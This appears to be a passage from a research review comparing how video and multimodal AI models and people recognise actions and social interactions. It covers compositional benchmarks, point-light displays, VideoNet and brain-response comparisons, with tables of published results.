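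RCORE's trade-off is worthwhile only if new pairs are common enough. With InternVideo2 on EK100-com, it gains 7.0 points on new pairs and loses 6.3 on familiar ones, so it gets more clips right overall only if new pairs make up more than about 47% of them. New pairs make up 56% of this test set because the researchers moved pairs between the sets at random, but they would probably be much rarer in an ordinary kitchen. On Sth-com, the threshold is only about 23%.

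Ahn and colleagues also tried a version of InternVideo2 with a visual encoder about 11 times as large, but with C2C, its accuracy on new pairs in Sth-com was 35.0%, lower than the smaller version's 39.5%.

### Tuning the score with the test labels

Ordinary training never raises the scores of new pairs, so they tend to be too low. Researchers often correct for this by adding a constant to the score of every new pair, a method called bias calibration. If the familiar pair "opening drawer" scores 5.0 and the new pair "closing drawer" scores 4.6, adding 0.5 to the new pair changes the answer to "closing drawer" for every clip with those scores, whatever the person is doing.

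According to Ahn and colleagues, earlier work often used the test labels to choose this constant. A larger constant raises accuracy on new pairs and lowers it on familiar ones, and researchers can use the labels to find the value that works best on that test. In real use, nobody would have those labels. Earlier work also restricted the possible answers to pairs that occur in the dataset. For Sth-com, this removes at least 87% of the possible pairs, including many wrong answers the model might otherwise choose.

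The size of RCORE's lead over C2C depends on the procedure. With CLIP on Sth-com, the harmonic mean of accuracy on familiar and new pairs is 43.2% for RCORE and 42.8% for C2C under the older procedure. When the models choose among all possible pairs with no constant, RCORE scores 38.7% and C2C scores 36.5%. The only available comparison with LogicCAR, a method from *Zero-shot Compositional Action Recognition with Neural Logic Constraints* (2025), uses the older procedure because LogicCAR's code isn't public. In that comparison, a stronger version of RCORE scores 46.1% and LogicCAR scores 45.2%.

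Choosing the constant on the validation set is fairer, and it removes part of RCORE's advantage. With a constant of 0.07, C2C's accuracy on new pairs in Sth-com rises from 30.1% to 34.0%, about the same as RCORE achieves with its full training procedure (33.9%). RCORE is still more accurate on familiar pairs (45.0% against 42.1%) and on the verbs in new pairs (59.0% against 56.6%). The verb result is the best evidence that RCORE improves recognition as well as correcting a preference for familiar answers.

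### From a punching bag to a person

A verb can also appear in a new context where more than the object changes. Abdullah, Claypoole and colleagues (2025), in *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person*, grouped specific actions under general labels such as "punching". They put "punching bag" in one set and "punching person (boxing)" in another, trained models on one set using only the general labels, and tested them on both. They then swapped the sets and repeated the experiment.

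They did this with three video collections. K400-TA groups 205 Kinetics classes under 41 labels, and SSv2-TA groups 149 Something-Something classes under 26. Syn-TA has 10,000 computer-generated videos of simple shapes doing things like falling, merging or orbiting, with 100 specific motions under 20 labels. The table shows accuracy on the general labels in familiar contexts, then in new ones, for five of the 13 models.

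| Model | Syn-TA | K400-TA | SSv2-TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 99.1 → 70.2 | 95.0 → 63.7 | 79.9 → 45.8 |
| X3D | 93.7 → 58.5 | 81.2 → 49.9 | 72.7 → 41.8 |
| EZ-CLIP | 98.3 → 52.4 | 86.9 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 34.8 |
| ViFi-CLIP | 79.7 → 35.5 | 93.2 → 60.4 | 58.7 → 30.7 |
| FROSTER | 89.4 → 31.8 | 96.0 → 69.2 | 57.7 → 30.7 |

All 13 models did worse in new contexts but still far better than chance (5% or less). Larger models tended to do better on K400-TA, where objects and scenes help identify the action, but not on SSv2-TA, where the order of events matters more.

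The drops on K400-TA are hard to interpret because some of its labels don't describe one movement. "Gardening" includes arranging flowers, planting trees and stomping grapes, so a model can't learn a single gardening motion and apply it elsewhere. Syn-TA has more consistent labels, but its two sets also use different shapes and backgrounds. The backgrounds caused part of the problem, but not all of it. When Abdullah and colleagues replaced them with a plain one, every model improved, with FROSTER's harmonic mean rising from 46.9% to 59.5% and AIM's from 82.2% to 84.0%.

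Abdullah and colleagues tried to improve transfer by giving EZ-CLIP separate branches for the general motion and its specific context. On one half of SSv2-TA, this raised accuracy from 64.9% to 69.2% in familiar contexts, but only from 34.3% to 35.5% in new ones.

### New pairs in photographs

HICO-DET's standard held-out combinations test the same ability in still images. Takemoto, Yamada and colleagues (2023), in *HICO-DET-SG and V-COCO-SG*, made this test stricter by choosing the new pairs at random and repeating the test with three different selections. Each selection uses 540 of HICO-DET's 600 pairs for training and 60 for testing. They discarded any photograph with labels from both groups, so if "wash horse" is a test pair, a photograph of someone washing a horse can't enter the training set under another label, such as "hold horse".

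They tested four specialised detectors. The figures are mAP, and those for the new split are averages over the three selections.

| Detector | Original HICO-DET | HICO-DET-SG |
|---|---|---|
| STIP | 31.6 | 25.0 |
| QPIC | 29.6 | 20.8 |
| FGAHOI | 36.9 | 6.3 |
| HOTR | 26.3 | 2.9 |

FGAHOI scored highest on the original test but only 6.3% on new pairs. It was the only one of the four models that couldn't start from a fully pretrained object detector, which may partly explain the drop. Without that pretraining, STIP scored zero on new pairs, but QPIC still scored 13.2%. STIP finds the people and objects before it classifies their interactions, and Takemoto and colleagues suggest that this separation helps.

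STIP still made the same kind of mistake as the video models. It was trained on examples of people straddling horses and washing cars and elephants, but in testing it predicted "straddle" for a person washing a horse.

Scores fell much further on V-COCO-SG. STIP's score dropped from 70.4% to 6.7%, and the other models scored below 5%. V-COCO-SG has only 160 training pairs, and Takemoto and colleagues think a greater variety of pairs would help models learn verbs separately from objects.

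These detectors are older than most of the systems that now lead on HICO-DET, and later work seems to have kept to the standard lists. *HOID-R1* (2025), for example, uses the rare-first list. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) applies the same design to generated images. It uses an image model to show the result of an action on a photograph, and keeps some verb-object pairs out of training for a separate test.

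### What a correct answer would establish

If a model could reliably name new verb-object pairs when choosing among all possible pairs, its use of a verb would not depend on the objects it had learned the verb with. That would rule out the simplest shortcut, answering "opening" for every drawer. But it wouldn't show that the model had recognised the movement, because other cues can carry over to new objects. For example, a model could answer "closing" because the drawer is shut in the last frame, without tracking the hand.

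A model can also find the right label from the object named in it. Abdullah and colleagues retrained the models that match video with text on specific labels instead of general ones. On unfamiliar actions in K400-TA, EZ-CLIP's accuracy was 74.0% with specific labels and 66.7% with general ones, even though there were more than twice as many specific labels to choose from. This is probably because specific labels often name an object, such as a goat or candles, that CLIP's pretraining already helps the model find. On Syn-TA, where the labels name few recognisable objects, EZ-CLIP's accuracy was only 24.9% with specific labels, compared with 52.4% with general ones. Success on a new verb-object pair is therefore more informative when the test shows the same object with several different verbs.

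Failure can be ambiguous too, because a verb doesn't always describe the same movement. People pull a drawer open but twist a bottle open, so a model that has learned "opening" from drawers may not have learned anything that helps it recognise opening a bottle. Li and colleagues note that an object's appearance also changes with the verb, since a book looks different when someone bends it than when someone closes it.

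Some verbs depend on more than movement. In Sth-com, C2C misclassified 192 of about 194 clips of someone pretending to tear a piece of paper, most often as "tearing just a little bit". The hands may move similarly in both cases, and the model has to detect that the paper stays whole.

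## Can models tell actions apart by movement?

Researchers have two ways to make scenes and objects useless as clues. They can show the person only as a few moving dots, or they can keep the ordinary video but offer only answers that fit the same setting, such as two figure-skating jumps that differ in how the skater takes off.

### People as moving dots

In 1973, the psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed viewers point-light displays, which are films of people with bright spots at their main joints and everything else dark. Viewers needed only ten or twelve moving spots to see someone walking, running or dancing. *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action* (Han, Wang and Zhang, 2024) cites later experiments in which people could also judge a person's sex, identity or emotions from the spots.

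The displays remove scenery, clothing and objects, but they don't isolate movement completely, because a still frame of dots can show a posture. In one variant, the dots sit at random points along the limbs and jump to new points in every frame, so no dot follows a limb's path. People can still recognise actions in this variant, probably from the sequence of postures.

Han and colleagues trained video models on ordinary clips of ten actions, chosen because they depend little on objects or scenery, and tested them on the same actions shown as moving dots. Existing models did only slightly better than chance. The researchers also built a model that receives only estimates of how each patch of the picture moves between frames, and it beat the others by up to 29%. It trained on the same clips, so they contain enough information about movement to help with the dots, but the other models had apparently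 learned to rely on something else.

*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) introduces ActPLD, a similar test for language models. It has 158 displays of single-person actions and 70 of two-person interactions, all made from motion-capture recordings. The single-person displays cover about 40 labels, with many repeats, such as 16 of walking and 13 of dancing.

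For each display, the model chooses from three labels. The two wrong labels come from unrelated groups, so "squat down" is never offered when the correct answer is "sit down". In a second version of the task, the model chooses the person's intention instead of the action. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time in both versions.

| Model | One person, action | One person, intention | Two people, action | Two people, intention |
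|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 36.7% | 41.4% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.3% | 44.3% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.1% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.1% | 36.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 34.8% | 37.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.7% | 45.6% | 27.1% | 34.3% |

Two human test-takers got 93.3% on single-person actions and about 95% on interactions, while the models scored close to chance. In 19 tests out of 20, a model that guessed would score between about 26% and 41% on 158 questions, and between about 22% and 44% on 70 questions. Only four of the 24 scores in the table fall outside those ranges, all of them above, so the models may have some ability, but not much.

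However, the test gave the models very little information. Each model received eight consecutive frames from the middle of the display, at only 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames per second, eight frames cover about a quarter of a second, which is less than one step of a walk. Gemini received its frames as a single picture, arranged in a grid. If the two human participants watched whole displays, they had far more information. Some labels, such as "drink soda" and "nursery rhyme", would also be hard to identify from dots however long the display lasted.

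### Are the dots just unfamiliar?

A model trained on photographs and ordinary video may fail because it doesn't interpret the dots as a body. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), from much the same team, describes a version of Gemini 2.0 that mistook a still point-light figure for a constellation. Later versions recognised the body, but rotating the picture by 20 degrees disrupted all the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may have learned what a typical point-light figure looks like without being able to work out a body from the positions of its joints.

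*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) asks models to write code that animates a point-light figure, and people judge the animations. According to Kadambi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but scores were fairly low across the models. Unfamiliar pictures can't explain the low scores, since the models had no pictures to interpret. But writing coordinates for a dozen joints over time is a strange task too, and most people who recognise a walk instantly couldn't do it.

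Results on point-light displays therefore don't establish whether a model can follow movement in normal video. Testing this requires ordinary-looking video and answer choices that differ only in the movement.

### Similar moves in the same setting

*VideoNet* takes this approach with 1,000 actions from 37 fields, including figure skating, ballet, suturing and yo-yo. Many of its actions differ in a single detail. In pen spinning, a "thumbaround" and a "thumbaround reverse" differ only in the direction of rotation. In skating, one difference between a flip jump and a Salchow is that the skater takes off for the flip using the toe pick (the teeth at the front of the blade).

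The benchmark's developers gave paid workers, rather than specialists, a definition of each action and asked for seven clips from different videos. Three other workers checked whether each clip showed the action, and another trimmed it where necessary. The final set has five clips per action, and half of all the clips are no longer than five seconds. People with expertise in seven of the fields then checked 620 clips and confirmed 605 of the labels (97.6%).

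Each multiple-choice question has one right answer and three wrong ones from the same field. If the wrong answers were chosen at random, a model could often find the right one from the scene or the players' positions, for example when telling an alley-oop dunk from a free throw. The developers therefore asked GPT-4.5 for actions that look alike, such as an alley-oop dunk and a put-back dunk. They then used o3, a reasoning model, to look for pairs that could happen in the same clip and for patterns that might reveal the answer, and revised the list using its suggestions.

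| Model | All fields | Food and drink | Sports | Dance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9% | 94.1% | 65.7% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.7% | 92.5% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% | 92.5% | 67.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 93.6% | 65.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0% | 74.5% | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| Random guessing | 25.5% | 26.1% | 25.8% | 26.5% |

The models did best on food and drink, where objects still help identify the action. For example, the developers could hardly find a wrong answer for air-frying that also involves an air fryer. In dance, which offers few such clues, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only six points better than guessing.

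People without specialist knowledge scored 68.5%, about the same as the four larger models. The best models therefore do about as well at this task as ordinary viewers, who may not know terms such as "Salchow", a figure skating jump.

High scores on older benchmarks didn't carry over to VideoNet. ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP, has a top-5 accuracy of 98.2% on Kinetics. When it had to decide whether a VideoNet clip showed a named action, it was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers used one similarity threshold for all 1,000 actions, which made the test harder because some action names may produce higher similarities than others whatever the clip shows. But even choosing the best threshold using the test answers raised the score only to 53.5%.

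### What one frame is worth

The developers also used yes/no questions to study what the models were missing. Half the clips show the named action, and the other half show one of its close alternatives. The table gives accuracy with different kinds of help.

| | Middle frame only | Whole clip | Clip and definition | Clip and three example clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.6% | 72.9% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
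| GPT-5.4 | 66.5% | 72.4% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6% | 70.3% | 70.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.8% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 66.2% |
| People | – | 64.6% | 69.1% | 78.8% |

The models could get most of their above-chance score from a single frame. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22 points above chance with the whole clip and 19.4 with only the middle frame, while GPT-5 scored 22.9 and 16.6. The middle frame of a well-trimmed clip probably shows a posture that helps identify the action. The rest of the clip, which contains all of the movement, added only about two to six points for the models in the table.

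The rest of the clip may add little because the models receive few of its frames. The standard setting for the GPT and Gemini models was one frame per second, so they received about five frames from a typical five-second clip. The typical soccer clip is only 3.2 seconds long. A skater's jump takes less than a second, so a model could miss the take-off.

The developers tested this by giving GPT-5.4 more frames per second. Its accuracy rose from 72.4% at one frame per second to 73.7% at two and 74.4% at four. On sports, it rose from 71.5% to 74.0%. They conclude that denser sampling isn't enough to solve the problem. The small gains support this only up to four frames per second, which is still a low rate for fast actions. A pen can circle a thumb in about a quarter of a second, so frames that far apart might show it in nearly the same place each time, with no sign of which way it went. A test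 at 15 or 30 frames per second would show much more clearly whether the model can use movement when the frames capture it.

### Do the models know the moves?

A model might detect a movement accurately but lack the definition of a term such as "Salchow", in which case providing one should help. The developers wrote definitions that describe what to look for, and these raised people's accuracy by 4.5 points. The definitions raised accuracy by half a point or less for the GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered it by two points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the main evidence for the developers' view that such models already have knowledge of the moves.

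An earlier draft of *VideoNet* includes an example of what goes wrong instead. In a Biellmann spin, the skater reaches back, grabs the blade of the free skate and pulls the leg up behind the head. Gemini 2.5 Pro described this correctly without a definition, but then reported that the skater in the clip grabbed the blade with both hands about five seconds in, though she never did. This resembles the false reports of absent actions described earlier.

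Example clips could help by showing the movement itself, which words can't do. When people also had the definition, three clips raised their accuracy by 13.6 points, from 69.1% to 82.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 7.0 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 4.8. The developers take this as evidence that models learn much less from examples than people do.

Accuracy combines two things here, however. One is how well someone can tell the actions apart, and the other is how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies such decisions, separates them with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

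d′ = z(share of "yes" answers when the action is present) − z(share of "yes" answers when it is absent)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that the answers don't distinguish the two kinds of clip at all. Without examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro said yes to 65.1% of clips with the action and 21.1% of those without it:

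z(0.651) − z(0.211) = 0.39 − (−0.80) = 1.19

The table applies the same calculation to *VideoNet*'s published results, before and after the three examples.

| | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with definitions | 86.5% → 93.4% | 48.4% → 28.1% | 1.14 → 2.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% → 73.3% | 29.9% → 20.7% | 1.19 → 1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% → 41.0% | 21.1% → 6.7% | 1.19 → 1.27 |
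| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.4% → 72.7% | 50.8% → 22.5% | 1.35 → 1.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.9% → 72.3% | 28.4% → 39.9% | 0.49 → 0.85 |

After seeing examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered yes much less often, which lowered its accuracy even though its ability to tell the actions apart, measured by d′, hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash's d′ also hardly changed, but its accuracy rose 4.8 points because the examples corrected its tendency to answer yes too often. Only people became much better at telling the actions apart, while Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.4 improved less.

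The developers suggest that Gemini may give too much weight to incidental details of the examples, such as the background or camera angle, and so reject clips filmed differently. They also found that the wording of the prompt affects how often models answer yes. When a prompt told GPT-4o to allow for natural variation, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 87.2% on clips with the action and fell from 73.2% to 55.2% on clips without it. Its overall accuracy changed by about one point.

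Each human score is based on the majority vote of three people on each of 698 questions, which is usually more accurate than one person's answers. The models received examples without definitions, so the closest comparison is with people who had no definitions. Examples raised those people's accuracy from 64.6% to 78.8%, only 2.5 points above GPT-5.4 with examples. With one close comparison and no examples, GPT-5.4 was nearly eight points ahead of them, so people's advantage is in how quickly they learn a new move from seeing it.

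Training models on many examples helps them more than showing them three. The developers collected about 160,000 clips automatically by finding videos with an action's name in the title and only one action of that kind in the footage. Training on these clips raised the multiple-choice score of Molmo2-4B, a small open model, from 42.0% to 53.5%, above all the open models twice its size. The trained model also scored 7.7 points higher with the whole clip than with only the middle frame, a larger gain than any other model they tested. Small models can therefore learn to get more from a video, and a shortage of labelled examples explains part of their weakness. But the training used the names of the actions in the test, so the result is no longer zero-shot.

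### Judging how well someone does it

A coach has to notice differences within a single action, such as an elbow that is too low during a basketball shot. *ExAct* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 3,521 questions about 11 activities, including soccer, piano and bicycle repair. Each question pairs a clip with five comments, one from an expert who watched it. GPT-4o wrote the other four, for example by changing the mistake or giving the wrong reason for it.

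The researchers gave the five comments to several language models without the video and removed any question that more than a fifth of the models got right. Experts then watched the remaining clips and removed questions with more than one defensible answer. Both steps probably widen the gap between models and people by removing questions that are easy for language models or unclear to experts.

In the published version of *ExAct*, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.4%, and experts scored 82.0%. In the preprint, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 44.7%, and people without expertise scored 61.9%. Guessing would get 20%. Some of the questions test knowledge of technique as much as perception. For instance, one wrong comment is correct that a player doesn't bend their knees but wrong about the effect, which is a lower jump, not a lack of spin on the ball.

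Frame rate is a less likely explanation here than in *VideoNet*. Most of the clips last under ten seconds, and each model received 32 frames, so it usually had more than three per second. Accuracy for LLaVA-Video-72B, the best open model in the preprint, rose from 39.2% with eight frames to 41.6% with 32, then fell to 30.7% with 64. Yi and colleagues suggest that models of this kind aren't designed to process so many frames, so supplying more of the movement can lower accuracy unless the model has also trained on longer inputs.

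### Results from late 2026

The newest model *VideoNet* tested is GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Gemini 4 Argon has since done well on general questions about the order of events, so scores on specialist moves may have risen too. On the older benchmarks, the latest results still show a wide gap between actions that can be identified from the scene and those that can't.

In *VideoTED*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to base its answers on the steps of an action. For each training clip, another model wrote a "tree" with visible details at the bottom, the smaller actions they support above them, and the whole activity at the top. For example, two activities might both end with someone letting go of a pencil, but the tree also records what the hand did before that and where the pencil ended up. Qwen2.5-VL-7B practised naming the activity and, when most of its attempts failed,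 also learned from reasoning based on the tree.

| Unseen classes from | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 82.4% | 89.1% |
| Kinetics-400 | 69.8% | 74.1% |
| HMDB51 | 58.8% | 69.9% |
| Something-Something V2 | 11.2% | 17.1% |

On Something-Something V2, where recognising the objects hardly helps, the training raised the score by about half, to 17.1%. That is well above the 12.9% of the best CLIP-based system in the same comparison, but less than a fifth of the UCF101 score. The number of possible answers doesn't explain why the score is lower than on Kinetics-400, which has more than twice as many classes. However, many Something-Something V2 labels are close variants of each other, so some wrong answers may be near misses.

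*Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) gives an example of a similar limit in descriptions generated by the same family of models. Qwen2.5-VL described the general movement of a shot put but not its finer details. After ordinary further training, its descriptions were longer and included more about the scene, but they did not describe the action much better.

The trained model in *VideoTED* still receives only two frames per second, or about eight for a four-second clip. That may be enough to tell that a hand has let go of a pencil, but a quick flick of the wrist could fall between two frames.

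## How close do models come to human social perception?

Naming an action is only a small part of what people do when they watch others. To test models on social judgements, such as whether two people are talking or doing something together, researchers collect ratings or answers from many viewers and measure how closely a model's output matches these responses.

### Ratings of three-second clips

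In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025), Garcia, McMahon and colleagues tested more than 350 models on 250 clips of everyday social actions, the same collection that Qin and Isik used. At least ten people rated each clip on each of eight scales, including the size of the scene and how pleasant it seemed.

Most of the models were image networks (348), with eight video networks and a smaller group of text-only language models. The language models couldn't take video as input, so 150 people wrote one-sentence captions for the clips, at least five per clip.

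None of these models produces ratings. Garcia and colleagues therefore took the numbers that each network computes internally for a clip (its features) and fitted a weighted sum of them to the human ratings:

predicted rating = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The fitting method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ (human rating − predicted rating)² + α × Σ w²

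The first part is the error on the clips used for fitting, and the second penalises large weights. With about 4,700 features and only 200 clips, weights fitted without the penalty could reproduce all 200 ratings by coincidence and fail on new clips. The score is the correlation between predicted and human ratings on the other 50 clips, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The networks don't change, so the test measures whether their features already contain the information in a form a weighted sum can use.

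Even a perfect model wouldn't score 1, because people disagree with each other. The noise ceiling estimates the highest score this disagreement allows. If researchers split the raters into two groups and the groups' average ratings correlate at 0.80, a model that scores 0.60 has reached three-quarters of the ceiling. Some papers square the correlations first, which would give the same model 0.36 / 0.64, or 56%.

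The table compares the language model and the vision model with the highest average scores. The language model is the small paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the vision model is a large version of CLIP.

| Rating | Language model, from captions | CLIP, from video frames |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
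| Action directed at an object | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Acting together | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Pleasantness (valence) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Intensity (arousal) | 0.68 | 0.39 |

CLIP does at least as well as the language model on the three spatial scales and on pleasantness. It falls furthest behind on acting together and intensity. Of all the models, an image network scored best on each spatial scale and a language model scored best on each of the other five, even though there were far more image networks. Many vision models reached the noise ceiling for scene size, but Garcia and colleagues found a clear gap between models and people on the social scales.

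Processing video helped less than one might expect. The video networks did better than the image networks on communicating, pleasantness and intensity, but not on acting together. The image networks received seven frames of each clip, but in early trials a single frame gave almost the same results as seven.

With only 50 test clips, small differences between models mean little. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. Qin and Isik later dropped 26 of the 250 clips, three of them from the test set, and changed the fitting slightly. CLIP's score for communicating rose from 0.49 to 0.63, about the level of the language model in the table.

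### What the captions add

The language models received captions, not the scenes themselves, so their lead over the vision models doesn't mean that they perceive social scenes better. A person watched each clip and chose what to mention, following instructions that asked for the "actions and interactions" of the people in it. A caption such as "two women are talking" almost states that the women are communicating.

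Garcia and colleagues masked some of the words to test which ones mattered. Masking the verbs lowered the scores for communicating, while masking the nouns made no clear difference. The opposite was true for ratings of whether an action was directed at an object. Shuffling the words affected only two of the eight scales, so the models mostly used the words themselves rather than sentence structure.

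The result does show that people's descriptions contain information about social judgements that is harder to extract from the vision networks' features. Those features may lack the information, or they may contain it in a form that a weighted sum fitted to 200 clips can't use.

An early test of a multimodal language model found a similar difference between text and video. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 judged what a robot should communicate in various situations. It agreed with people much better when given written summaries than when given the videos (a correlation of 0.57 for the videos). It described only half of the videos correctly. A model can therefore miss rude behavior in a video even if it would judge a written description of that behavior to be rude. In one video, GPT-4 missed that a robot was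 driving so close to people that they had to step aside.

### Brain responses

Four people also watched the clips in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Garcia and colleagues fitted the models' features to these responses in the same way. The next table shows the two networks with the highest average scores, along with hand-designed features from an earlier study of the same clips. X3D-S is a video network trained on Kinetics, and BEiT v2 is an image network.

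| Brain region | Responds to | X3D-S | BEiT v2 | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle temporal area | Motion | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Extrastriate body area | Bodies | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Posterior superior temporal sulcus | Social interaction | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Anterior superior temporal sulcus | Social interaction | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
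| Parahippocampal place area | Places | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The video network has a large advantage in the region that responds to motion, a smaller one in the region that responds to bodies, and none in the two regions most closely tied to social interaction, where the hand-designed features do about as well as either network. Scanner measurements are noisier in some regions than in others, and noise limits how high any model can score, so a low score can partly reflect noise. Garcia and colleagues plotted this limit next to each region's scores and still judged that the models fell much further short in the regions for motion, bodies and interaction than in those for faces and places.

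No language model scored best in any brain region. Captions therefore helped predict what people would say about a clip but not how their visual brain areas would respond. This counts against the idea that viewers reach their judgements by first describing the scene to themselves. Garcia and colleagues also point out that people make many of these judgements quickly and automatically.

### Twelve numbers for two people

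Qin and Isik suspected that vision networks lack information about where people are and which way they face in three-dimensional space. They used software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 joints and landmarks on both people's bodies, 270 numbers in all, and averaged them over the clip. They then reduced these to 12 numbers, with three per person for the position of the point between the eyes and three for the direction of the head.

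The table's second column shows how many of the 351 vision networks predicted the ratings worse than the full set of joints. The last two columns show what happened when Qin and Isik added the 12 numbers to each network's features.

| Rating | Networks that the joints outperformed | Average gain from adding the 12 numbers | Networks that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 93% | +0.06 | 92% |
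| Distance between the people | 74% | +0.08 | 87% |
| Facing each other | 99% | +0.29 | 99% |
| Communicating | 76% | +0.15 | 92% |
| Acting together | 98% | +0.08 | 66% |

The 12 numbers did almost as well as all 270, with correlations that differed by 0.03 on average. Depth was essential, since a flat version with only positions and directions within the picture scored 0.29 lower on average than the full set of joints. The flat version doesn't show whether two people who appear side by side in a frame are close together or several metres apart.

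Some of this is unsurprising, since the directions of two heads almost define whether people face each other. The gain for communicating is more informative because the 12 numbers don't include mouths, hands or expressions. Networks whose features carried more information about 3D position and direction tended to match people better on communicating, with a correlation of 0.52 across networks. There was no such relation for the size of the scene.

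The joints' lead over the average network was statistically significant only on the facing scale, and about a quarter of the networks did better than the joints on distance and communicating. Qin and Isik conclude that people rely on 3D pose to make these judgements, but the correlations can't establish that. People who are talking usually stand close and face each other, so pose would predict the ratings even if viewers were relying on expressions or gestures. Clips that changed only the pose would be a better test.

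The pose software shows why a network's low score calls for caution. The software's output predicted the ratings well, but the internal features it computes the pose from did worse than the average vision network. A second program had corrected the depth estimates, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a network can evidently process body position without representing it in a way that a weighted sum can use.

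Averaging over the clip also removes movement. The 12 numbers are the same whether someone leans in and then back or does the reverse, so these ratings depend less on movement than the point-light tests do. Longer clips, where people take turns or react to each other, would probably need more than an average pose.

### Does training on actions help?

If recognising actions and perceiving social scenes use the same ability, networks trained to classify actions should match people better than other networks do. The original comparison can't settle this because all the networks trained on Kinetics were video networks and all the others were image networks. Any difference could come from the action labels or from processing several frames.

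Individual scores show little sign that training on action labels helps. In Qin and Isik's results, the four vision networks with the highest averages across the five scales are all versions of CLIP, which learned from captions rather than action labels. The largest of these scored 0.78 on facing and 0.63 on communicating. Of two networks trained on the action labels in Kinetics, SlowFast scored 0.57 on facing and 0.56 on communicating, and I3D scored 0.30 on facing and 0.61 on communicating.

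Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, provide better evidence. They showed 245 participants three clips at a time from the same collection and asked which was the odd one out, based on what the people in the clips were doing. They used the resulting 49,484 judgements to calculate how similar people find each pair of clips, then measured how similar each model's features were for the same pairs.

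The table shows the squared correlation between the two sets of similarities. V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 are recent video networks trained to predict missing parts of unlabelled video. V-JEPA 2 has achieved leading results on action understanding.

| Model | Before training on human judgements | After |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (smaller version) | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| X3D-M, trained on Kinetics | 0.124 | – |
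| Best language model, from captions | 0.134 | – |
| Noise ceiling | 0.213 | 0.213 |

X3D-M, an older and much simpler network, matched human social judgements more closely than either V-JEPA network did before the extra training. Strong results on action recognition therefore don't guarantee a close match to those judgements.

For the extra training, Garcia and Isik used the odd-one-out choices. Suppose that people judged clips *i* and *j* to be alike and *k* to be the odd one out. If *d* is the distance between two clips' features, the penalty is:

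max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2)

The penalty is zero when *j* is at least 0.2 closer to *i* than *k* is. A second term compares the similarities across a larger group of clips. Training changed less than 2% of each network's weights and used none of the 50 test clips.

Training on human choices almost tripled the smaller network's score, to 78% of the noise ceiling, while its accuracy at recognising UCF101 actions stayed about the same. UCF101 accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how closely a network matches human judgements. Training on the similarity of captions instead raised the score only to 0.123, which suggests that the human judgements included something the captions had left out.

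The ceiling in this test is low, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.46 before squaring, because there are few judgements of the test clips. The data come from 368 sets of three clips, or fewer than two judgements for each pair covered. Reaching 78% of this ceiling is good evidence that the network improved, but weaker evidence that it perceives similarity as people do.

### Questions about social scenes

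Multimodal language models can answer questions directly, without any fitting. *SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,455 multiple-choice questions about 2,792 TikTok and YouTube videos that average about half a minute. Some questions cover visible cues, such as what a child does with his hand. Others cover what viewers have to infer, such as why an adult bends down slowly on finding a child hiding under a table. A third group covers what will happen next, or what would happen if something were different.

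| Model | Visible cues | Inferred states | Prediction | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 52.7% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
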